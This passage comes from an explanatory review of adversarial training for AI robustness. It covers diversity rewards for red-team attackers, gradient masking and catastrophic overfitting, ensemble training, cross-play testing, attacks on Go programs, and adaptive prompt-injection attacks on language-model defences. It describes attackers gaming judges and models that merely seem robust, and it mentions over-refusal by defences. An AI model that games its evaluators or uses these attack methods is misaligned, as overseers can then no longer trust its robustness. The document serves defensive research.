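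One possible cause of such collapses is that a separate novelty bonus can reward useless attacks. If all 16 attacks on a request fail, success contributes nothing to the update, and novelty alone determines which ones become more likely. The attacker may then learn to write strange text that has no chance of working. Multiplying novelty by success avoids this, because a failed attack gets no reward, however original it is. But the attacker then learns nothing from requests on which every attack fails.

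*DiveR-CT* (2024) uses constrained reinforcement learning to train an attacker that must reach a set level of success and can otherwise concentrate on variety. Once the attacker reaches that level, it has no incentive to give up variety for a few more successes. The paper also reports that safety training on its more varied attacks made target models more resistant, the most important result for joint training.

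Two further ideas come from *diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model*. One is to withhold the reward for any prompt the attacker has already discovered, which forces it to keep searching. The other is to train two attackers together and reward them for the KL divergence between them, so that each avoids what the other does. Rewording alone can satisfy both. Changing one word may be enough to make a prompt count as new, and two attackers can have a high KL divergence just because one opens with "Hello" and the other with "Good morning".

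### Assigning varied goals

Beutel and colleagues gave the attacker different goals so that variety depended less on the reward. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no test for whether the target's answer meets it. The attacker receives one goal at a time, along with an example attack that it should stay fairly close to. The examples differ, so staying close to them keeps the attacks varied.

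The attacker could still use the same style, such as a satirical article, for every goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded each new attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. To focus this reward on style, they removed the directions that reflect the goals from the embeddings before comparing attacks. Two attacks with the same format would then count as similar even if their goals differed.

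Their best results came from indirect prompt injections, where success was measured only by the test for the assigned goal. The success rate rose from 2% to between 32% and 42%, while the distance between attacks fell only from 0.23 to about 0.20. No other remedy here raised success so much with so little loss of variety.

The attackers still found ways to game the rewards:

- **Padding.** Adding arbitrary text made attacks look more different without changing how they worked, so Beutel and colleagues penalised length.
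- **Ignoring the goal.** For harmful requests, the success reward was the average of a general harmfulness score and the test for the assigned goal. An attack that produced the wrong kind of harm could therefore still earn half the reward. The attackers with several attempts met their assigned goals only 3% of the time, although the general judge counted about 80% of their attacks as successes.

Multiplying the two scores would remove the half reward but would also make successes rarer at the start of training. Beutel and colleagues mention this option but don't report testing it. They multiplied the overall success score by the rewards for style, length and similarity to the example, so that the attacker couldn't neglect any of them entirely.

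The reward for differing from earlier attempts compares an attack only with previous ones at the same goal, so the attacker could learn one routine of five styles and repeat it for every goal. To close this gap, the developer could also compare attacks across goals.

Developers can assign kinds of attack as well as goals. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which already rewards the attacker for following its instructions, suggests using several sets of instructions to increase variety but doesn't test this. The attacker could follow such instructions only superficially, for example by adding a token riddle to its usual thriller. A stricter test would remove the assigned element, here the riddle, and check whether the attack still works. If it does, it shouldn't count as the assigned kind of attack.

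### Building variety into the search

In quality-diversity search, the developer defines a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and the algorithm keeps the best attack found for each cell. A new attack replaces an old one only if it does better in the same cell, so a very successful attack written as a thriller can't displace a mediocre one written as a riddle.

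The best-known example for language models is Rainbow Teaming, which sorts attacks into a grid of predefined categories. Beutel and colleagues agree that it finds diverse attacks but object that people have to specify more of the variety in advance. The grid can't reveal a kind of attack that its designer left out, and copies of one attack can fill several cells if they are mislabelled. For example, a thriller that mentions a riddle might fill both the "thriller" and "riddle" cells.

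Another approach trains the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the best one. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the attacker should write them in a ratio of six to five. Ordinary reward maximisation would eventually lead it to write the first almost exclusively, unless a penalty prevented this.

Proportional sampling preserves variety among texts, but not necessarily among strategies. Suppose the thriller has 1,000 wordings that work and the riddle has ten, all equally successful. Under proportional sampling, the attacker would write thrillers 99% of the time. To correct this, the developer could divide each attack's reward by the number of working wordings for its strategy, but that again requires a reliable way to tell strategies apart.

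Whichever remedy a developer chooses, it makes sense to measure variety in at least one way that the reward doesn't use. Among the trained attackers in Beutel and colleagues' experiments on harmful requests, the one rewarded for style and the one rewarded for overall difference each scored highest on the measure it was rewarded for. A separate model could label the strategy behind each attack, with people checking a small sample of the labels. This would show whether an attacker has learned new kinds of attack or only new ways to score well.

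## Stopping the target from merely disabling its training attacker

A target's loss can fall because it learns to resist attacks or because it changes in a way that makes the attacker's method produce weak attacks. In the second case, the target looks robust in training but remains vulnerable to other methods. Researchers understand this failure best in image classifiers, where the mathematics is simple.

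### Adversarial training and the single-step attack

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. In adversarial training, the developer applies such changes to the training images and trains the classifier to label them correctly anyway. If *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the classifier's loss, the aim is to minimise the average of

max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*),

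where the maximum covers every change δ that moves no pixel by more than a limit ε. The attacker's job is to find the maximum. The attacker here is a calculation on the target's own weights rather than a trained model, so whenever the target changes, its attacker changes too.

The attack that needs the least compute, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It calculates the slope of the loss for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Multi-step attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and recalculate the slope each time. They are stronger, but training against *N* steps takes roughly *N* times as long as ordinary training.

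### The degenerate minimum

Replacing the true maximum with a single-step attack changes the problem, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out. The developer now minimises *L*(*x* + δ<sub>FGSM</sub>, *y*), and a flexible enough classifier can bring this close to zero in two ways:

- **Robustness.** No permitted change raises the loss much, so *L*(*x* + δ<sub>FGSM</sub>, *y*) ≈ max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) ≈ 0.
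- **A misleading slope.** Harmful changes exist, but the slope at *x* doesn't lead to them, so *L*(*x* + δ<sub>FGSM</sub>, *y*) is far below max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*).

Tramèr and colleagues call the misleading slope a degenerate minimum and relate it to reward hacking, because the classifier meets its formal objective without doing what the developer wanted.

For example, take an image with one pixel, which the attacker may change by up to 1 in either direction, and suppose the loss is

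*L*(δ) = 0.1 + 0.2δ + δ² − 1.2δ³.

The slope at δ = 0 is +0.2, so the single-step attack moves to δ = +1, where the loss has fallen back to 0.1. The dangerous change is at δ = −1.

| Attack | Final δ | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| One full step | +1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two half steps | +1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Random half step, then a half step along the slope | +1 or −1, equally often | 0.1 or 2.1 | 90% or 12% |
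| Best possible | −1 | 2.1 | 12% |

A truly robust classifier with a loss of 0.1 everywhere would get the same training loss, so training against one full step does not favor it. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where a model's gradients are no longer useful to attackers but its weaknesses remain.

Tramèr and colleagues found this in a real classifier, an Inception v3 model from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The model had been trained on single-step attacks that push an image towards the label it rates least likely. That attack caused errors on 26.6% of images. Adding a random step first raised the error rate to 64.8%, while taking two steps along the slope raised it to 58.3%. As in the example, a first step along the slope near the image worked less well than one in a random direction.

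Attacks made on this classifier were also less effective against a different model. They fooled an ordinary Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for attacks made on an ordinary Inception v3. So the target had learned to resist a certain kind of attack and had also made its attacker produce weaker ones.

### Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that a classifier trained on FGSM attacks labelled up to 88.7% of attacked images correctly, but only 76.6% of clean ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its changes to an image, and its single step is so predictable that the classifier can learn to infer the label from those changes. In effect, the attacker passed the label to the target, although it was not rewarded for doing so.

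When the attack used the least likely label instead, accuracy on attacked images fell back below accuracy on clean ones, but the classifier still wasn't robust. Under a multi-step version of the same attack, its accuracy fell to 1.5% at the largest ε, hardly better than the 0.7% of a classifier without adversarial training. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also found label leaking in attacks that did not use the correct label. Its explanation, which is closer to the one-pixel example, is that after training, a small step in the attack's direction can lower the loss.

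Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) describe a case of this in *Fast is better than free*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with ε at 8/255 of the brightness range. In some runs, robustness to PGD abruptly fell to zero, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Single step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
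| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Single step from a random starting point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with steps of 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

A random starting point seemed to solve the problem with almost no extra computation, and Wong and colleagues thought it worked by making the attacks more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found instead that variety wasn't crucial and that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, so the linear approximation is more accurate. The collapse returned at larger values of ε, and it can also return in longer runs. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed it from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

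### Defences that hid their gradients

People can also build gradient masking into a defence deliberately, for example by adding a processing step that has no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks that worked around the missing or misleading gradients defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with a multi-step attack was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

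Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking, which apply whether a person or a training run caused it. For instance, single-step attacks may do better than multi-step ones, or attacks without access to the model may do better than those with it. Random search may find harmful changes where gradient-based attacks find none. Allowing larger changes may not raise the success rate, although it should if the attack is working properly.

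### Where the problem stands in 2026

Catastrophic overfitting still happens, but researchers can now track it almost batch by batch. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the classifier kept resisting its single-step training attack. Testing with a weak three-step attack was also misleading, as measured robustness rose to 86%.

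Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average to those of the collapsed model. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. This is good evidence that the robust and collapsed minima can be close together, with nothing in the training loss to move the model back to the robust one.

Since the running average of the weights stayed robust during the collapse, Pan resets the weights to it whenever accuracy under the ten-step attack falls more than eight points below its best. Pan combines these resets with a base method designed to keep the average robust. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under a strong suite of attacks was then 50.5%, level with the best multi-step method in the comparison. Pan notes that four runs can't rule out a collapse rate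 as high as 53%. Resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too, and one collapsed run kept high accuracy under the ten-step attack, which was meant to detect collapse.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to attacks of a fixed size. One collapsed classifier resisted single-step changes of 6/255 much better than smaller ones of 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues observed in 2016 that training with one size gives robustness only to that size, and recommended random sizes. SORA draws each pixel's step at random, up to a limit that adapts during training. This varies the steps but also shortens many of them, so SORA's success doesn't settle whether variety prevents the collapse.

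Teymourian and colleagues also offer an early warning, which compares the slope the attack used with the slope at the attacked image. Training already computes both. In one run, their agreement began to fall about 50 batches before single-step and multi-step accuracy visibly diverged.

Researchers still don't agree on what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats both it and backdoor attacks as cases of a model overfitting to a trigger. That would make it similar to label leaking, because the classifier would be using the attack itself as a cue for how to respond.

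### Attacks that the target cannot influence

The degenerate minimum exists because the target's weights determine how strong the attacks on it are. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the attacks from other models, which they had trained beforehand and frozen. For each batch, their method, ensemble adversarial training, picks either the current target or one of the frozen models as the source of the attacks. A misleading slope in the target doesn't weaken attacks from a frozen model.

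The table gives error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column shows the error rate under the most damaging attack transferred from models not used in training.

| Target and source of training attacks | Clean images | Single-step attack on the target itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, itself only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, itself and two frozen models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
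| Inception v3, itself and three frozen models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two frozen models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

A developer who tested the target only with the single-step attack would have rejected every ensemble-trained model, even though those models were more robust against outside attackers.

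Tramèr and colleagues credit the gain mainly to separating the attacks from the target, because the third frozen model added so little. That seems plausible, but they never trained with just one frozen model, so the first gain could still have come partly from variety. The ensemble-trained models also remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks by attackers with access to their weights.

Much of the gain against transferred attacks didn't last either. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed attacks that depend less on the details of the model used to make them. They optimise one change for many slightly shifted copies of an image, which amounts to smoothing the gradient. Attacks made on four ordinary models then succeeded against the three ensemble-trained targets at these rates:

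| Attack | Inception v3, two frozen models | Inception v3, three frozen models | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Dong and colleagues' best attack | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

An attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reached 87% to 91% on the same three targets. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025), rotating images by one degree brought older attacks to between 82% and 92%. The revised abstract of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* acknowledges that later attacks reduced the models' accuracy.

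None of this contradicts the original theory, which bounds the error only against future attackers that are, on average, not much stronger than the frozen ones. Freezing the attackers stops the target from weakening them, but the target can still adapt to that generation's attack methods, so developers have to keep adding newer attacks.

### The counterpart in language models

The most suggestive case among language models is AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The targets it trained did well on three benchmarks but less well on "Do Anything Now" prompts, an older set of jailbreaks that typically tell the model to play a character without rules. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen 7B targets.

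| Test | Original model | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| "Do Anything Now" | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

With the larger attacker, training removed at least three quarters of the successful attacks on the first three tests but only 39% on the last. Doubling the attacker's size also helped much less on the last test than on WildJailbreak. If the attacker's narrow range of framings caused this, as the paper suggests, the target learned to resist that style more than to recognise harmful requests. Nobody has tested this by retraining the target against more varied attacks. AdvGame's Llama target also did badly on these prompts, so they may instead be difficult for several methods.

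AdvGRPO's training data also contain a clue much like label leaking. Harmful requests reach the target only after the attacker has rewritten them, while harmless ones arrive in their original, plain wording, so the attacker's style always predicts the right response. The target still complied with most harmless requests that looked suspicious, so it didn't learn to refuse everything suspicious, but it could have learned to refuse requests presented as help with a novel. Self-RedTeam removes this particular clue by having its attacker disguise harmless requests as well.

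Besides learning the attacker's style, the image classifiers also made the attacker's method itself less effective. This part of the parallel is weak for language models, where most attackers learn from rewards alone and so don't use a gradient that the target could distort. The timing also differs, because FGSM recalculates its attack from the target's current weights in every batch, so a change that distorts the gradient weakens the very next attack. A language-model attacker keeps writing whatever earlier rewards taught it until its own updates change its behavior.

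Something similar could still happen where the attacker relies on detailed feedback. Suppose a judge gives partial credit: 0.2 for a clumsy story, 0.3 for a polished story, 0 for a clumsy riddle and 1 for a polished riddle. An attacker that improves in small steps will polish its stories and never discover the polished riddle. An attacker like GPT-Red, which can often see the probabilities of the target's words, might also miss stronger attacks if those probabilities no longer showed how close an attack had come to succeeding. Both cases are hypothetical. The parallel would be much closer if a developer trained a target against GCG, which follows the target's gradient.

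The remedies carry over better than the mechanism does. *Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes, but doesn't test, adding jailbreaks in other styles from outside the training loop, even if the attacker stays narrow. This would resemble ensemble adversarial training, and the ImageNet results suggest also training against the current attacker and renewing the outside sources. One such source is attackers trained against other models, as GPT-Red was before OpenAI used its attacks on GPT-5.6.

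Kurakin and colleagues argued that accuracy should never be higher on attacked images than on clean ones, because that would mean the attack was helping the model. Likewise, if a target refuses harmful requests more reliably when the attacker disguises them than when they are stated plainly, it is probably treating the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Putting harmless requests into the same disguise would show whether the target refuses those too.

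## Testing whether the target is robust or only adapted to its partner

The attack success rate measured during joint training depends on the attacker and target, which are both changing, and on a judge that can make mistakes. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 4% in the PIN game. The target may have learned to protect the PIN in general, or only against this attacker. The attacker may have got worse, perhaps by settling on one story that the target always refuses. Or the target may still leak the PIN in 40% of exchanges while the judge recognises only one leak in ten. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these cases.

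To tell these explanations apart, the developer has to freeze the models and change one part of the game at a time.

### A cross-play table

Suppose a developer trains two attacker-target pairs, A and B, in separate runs and then freezes all four models. The table gives invented attack success rates. The last row is for new attackers, each trained from scratch against the frozen target named at the top of its column.

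| Attacker | Target A | Target B | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 4% | 41% | 55% |
| Attacker B | 39% | 6% | 52% |
| New attacker | 62% | not tested | 90% |

The 4% and 6% success rates show only that each target resists its own partner. Both attackers still succeed against the original model more than half the time (last column), so neither has become useless. If they had succeeded against it only 5% of the time, their weakness alone would have been enough to explain the low rates within the pairs.

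Target A almost always resists attacker A, but attacker B succeeds against it 39% of the time, even though B is no stronger than A against the original model. Most of target A's apparent robustness is therefore specific to attacker A. Target A did gain some general protection, as attacker B's success rate is a quarter lower against it than against the original model. Testing with attacker A alone would have suggested a reduction of more than 90%.

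The new attacker's 62% success rate shows that target A has weaknesses that attacker B didn't exploit. A new attacker with the same training budget reached 90% against the original model, so target A is only a little harder to break than the original.

If swapping partners between the two pairs had given attack success rates of about 7% while the new attacker still reached 62%, both pairs would probably have missed the same weakness.

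The column for the original model helps separate strong attackers from weak targets, which was difficult in La Malfa and colleagues' tournament. The number of attacks also matters. With 200 per cell, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the difference between 39% and 41% is too small to be meaningful.

### Exploitability

Let *u*(*a*, *t*) be the average reward of attacker *a* against target *t*. Let *v* be the value of the game, which is what the best possible attacker earns against the target that limits it most. The exploitability of *t* is

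max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *t*) − *v*.

In the PIN game, suppose the attacker earns 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. A target can avoid every leak by refusing everything, so *v* is 0, and exploitability equals the success rate of the best possible attacker.

A trained attacker only approximates the best possible one, so its success rate is a lower bound on the target's exploitability. The new attacker succeeded 62% of the time, so target A's exploitability is at least 0.62. If it had succeeded only 3% of the time, the bound would have been 0.03, but the true value could still have been 0.9 if the attacker was badly trained.

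A low attack success rate is convincing only if the attempt to raise it was strong, and it means little unless it is reported with the attacker's training compute, its access to the target and the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability.

### Frozen opponents and checkpoint grids

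It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, which use models the developer already has, because a target that fails one of them needs more work before anyone runs the others. At regular intervals, the developer can test the current target against a fixed set of frozen attackers, and the current attacker against the original target. If the attacker's success rate against the original target drops, the attacker has probably got weaker.

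A checkpoint grid pairs every saved attacker with every saved target. When training makes steady progress, later checkpoints of either model do better against any given opponent. When the models cycle through the same strategies, some late targets lose to early attackers.

Wallace and colleagues used such a grid to study GPT-Red's training method. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped when the target learned to resist its latest strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved target, so they weren't just cycling through old strategies, which could have produced much the same pattern. The grid covers only one kind of task, in which the target must put its developer's instructions above a user's.

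Tseng, McLean and colleagues published a fuller grid in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They started with KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and an attacker that could beat it. In each of nine rounds, they trained the target until its win rate against the latest attacker levelled off, then froze the target and trained the attacker against it. The target played only 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

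The targets typically beat all earlier attackers, except when the targets searched very little before each move, so they showed little sign of forgetting. The grid also showed that the attackers from rounds five, six and eight were weak. They did relatively poorly against their current targets, which could have been mistaken for robustness in the targets. But the ninth attacker beat every target, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three attackers had got stuck during training.

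All the models in a grid come from one run, so they may share a blind spot. Exchanging partners helps but requires a second run. A developer who can't do a second run could borrow an attacker someone else trained.

### Held-out attacks and domains

The developer can also keep some kinds of attack and whole areas of use out of training, then test the target on them at the end. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area, and all agentic coding tasks. OpenAI ran all the tests in this table itself, mostly with the same attacker that supplied the training attacks.

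| Test | Attacks from GPT-Red? | GPT-5.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Yes, at least in part | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Instructions planted in new agent scenarios | Yes, with queries to the target | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Yes | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
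| Attacks from a public competition | No, people wrote them | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |

The second test is much harder than replaying old text because GPT-Red can query the target and revise its attacks. But GPT-5.6 may have learned GPT-Red's style, and none of the tests in the table used a new attacker trained against the finished model.

The competition attacks came from a different source, a large public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). A perfect score on them shows that the improvement isn't confined to GPT-Red's style. But OpenAI replayed recorded attacks, so the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6, and the score doesn't show how the model would do against people who could study it.

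Average success rates can also understate the risk from repeated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives per-attempt success rates against Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, of about 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% for planted instructions. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% rate would mean a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

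The gains seem concentrated in the kinds of attack that GPT-Red practised most. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol resisted 91.0% of known attacks planted in search results and tool outputs, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4. But Sol was about as resistant as GPT-5.5 to multi-turn jailbreaks, which try to talk a model into harmful help over several messages. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. This pattern would be expected if robustness carries over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of attack, but it is only suggestive because OpenAI treats the jailbreak results as provisional.

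A single overall score can hide such differences. VentureBeat reports that attack success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 varied by an order of magnitude across the four settings Anthropic measured. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness can rise or fall between releases depending on the type of attack, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

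Held-out tests lose their value once a developer uses them to choose between checkpoints or fix particular weaknesses. At least one set should stay untouched until the end.

### New attackers against Go programs

Go provides the clearest evidence of what a newly trained attacker can reveal. The rules determine who wins and the game is zero-sum, so neither a fooled judge nor a shared reward can explain the results.

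In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained attackers against it. KataGo had learned by playing itself and was far stronger than any human. Their first attacker exploited a mistake KataGo made about when to end the game. Once a hard-coded rule was added to prevent this, the attacker won none of 1,000 games, so they repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it.

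This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although training the attacker took only about 14% of the compute used for KataGo. The attacker was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is a 50% win rate by symmetry, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The old attacker won none of 50 games against one of the resulting networks, though its true win rate could still be as high as about 6%. But after more training against the defended program, the attacker won 47% of games, even when KataGo searched much more. Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with later networks and other defences. In the table, "visits" measures how much the target searches before each move.

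| Target | New or retrained attacker's win rate | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Target from the nine-round run | 81% | 512 |
| The same target and attacker, with more search | 4% | 4,096 |
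| Go program with a different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round run comes closest to joint training of an attacker and a target. A new attacker that had never played the earlier targets won 81% of games against the final one, even though the run's checkpoint grid had shown no obvious problem. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the target. To a human player, the new attack looked only slightly different from the old ones.

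That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but extra search had not made the target safe. The run's own ninth attacker, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The 4% win rate therefore reflected the new attacker's weakness more than the target's robustness, which is a good reason to train several new attackers and report the highest success rate among them.

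The attackers should also have different starting points. Tseng and colleagues started from an early, half-trained attacker and found an attack on the December 2023 network that did not use rings and won 91% of games at 512 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that retraining more advanced attackers produced further variations on the cyclic attack, one of which still won 27% of games at 65,536 visits.

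The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks and make them less reliable, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They point out that Go should be an easy case, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves and robustness needn't reduce ordinary playing strength. A language model has to handle far more varied input, though it can refuse a request, which a Go program can't do.

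### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

A similar gap between old and new attacks appears in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers that adapted to each one. Their automated attackers used reinforcement learning, gradients or an evolutionary search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

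| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters input with a classifier | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

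Even a model with no added defence could look safe under fixed attacks. These attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search found a working attack in 75% of cases, typically within about 60 queries.

Most of these defences didn't involve joint training. The closest was Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a minimax objective, which means training against the strongest attacks the process could find. The reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless argue that for image classifiers, only training that optimises attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Their results are therefore a stronger argument against testing with fixed attacks than against joint training.

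For a jointly trained target, the equivalent test is to freeze it and train a new attacker against it, giving the attacker as much knowledge of the defence as a real one could obtain. At least one attacker should use a different search method from the training attacker's, in case the target has learned to make that method's feedback misleading, as classifiers with gradient masking do. Checking how varied the new attacks are also helps, since an attacker that tries only one idea gives a poor estimate of how exploitable the target is.

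### Human testers

People may think of attacks that no trained attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with those of their automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded.

Much of that advantage came from the number of participants. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done much better.

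GPT-Red may have reversed the earlier order, in which human attackers did better than automated ones. Wallace and colleagues report that, on OpenAI's copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 84% of the time on average and people 13%. Nasr and colleagues instead counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, so the human figures in the two papers aren't comparable. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

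Human testers are useful for testing a jointly trained target mainly because their habits didn't develop in the training loop. They should know how the defence works and have enough time to adapt to it. One skilled tester with a week may find more weaknesses than a hundred people with ten minutes each.

### A second judge and a human audit

If the training judge scores every test, its mistakes carry over into every cell of the cross-play table. A second judge should therefore come from a different model family or use a different method, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

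Attackers find mistakes in the grading. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. Wallace and colleagues' attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, for example by requesting a language whose characters the checking program counted as forbidden symbols. For later tests of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, OpenAI removed ambiguities from the grading and made it harder to exploit.

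Safe exchanges wrongly marked as failures make the target look worse than it is, while missed failures make it look better. People can find missed failures only by reading exchanges that the judge marked as safe. Suppose the judge marks 400 of 10,000 exchanges as failures, a rate of 4%, and all 400 are genuine, so checking only those would reveal no errors. People then read 200 random exchanges from the other 9,600 and find ten more failures. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests about 480 missed failures and a true rate of about 8.8%.

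### Harmless requests

Every test of how well a target resists attacks also needs to measure how well it does its ordinary tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence completed 74% of ordinary agent tasks, and their search found successful attacks in every case. With the PIGuard defence, attack success fell to 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore have come from blocking legitimate work.

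The harmless requests should include plain ones, suspicious-looking ones and ones in the training attacker's style. The developer should compare the results with the original model's. It should also test the whole product as well as the model, because filters around the model can also block legitimate requests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones and can inconvenience ordinary users.

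Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6's added robustness didn't reduce its general capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default, but they don't give figures for over-refusal. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. Improvement on both measures is much better evidence of robustness than a low attack success rate alone.

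### From symptoms to causes

The pattern of results often suggests which training choice to revisit. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table lists the likeliest.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The current attacker does worse than earlier ones against the original target | The attacker has got weaker or too narrow | Attacker's rewards, pretraining and variety of attacks |
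| Attacks rarely succeed within pairs but often do when partners are exchanged | Co-adaptation or a private code | Range of opponents, channel between the models |
| Exchanged partners rarely succeed, but a new attacker often does | Both runs share a blind spot | Starting models, outside attackers, variety of attacks |
| Early attacks work again on late targets | Cycling or forgetting | Update rule, archive of past opponents |
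| Rewording changes success much more for the trained target than for the original | A private code or overfitting to wording | Channel, KL penalty, rewording during training |
| Both rewards rise while people find failures that the judge missed | Collusion through judge errors | Rewards and judge |
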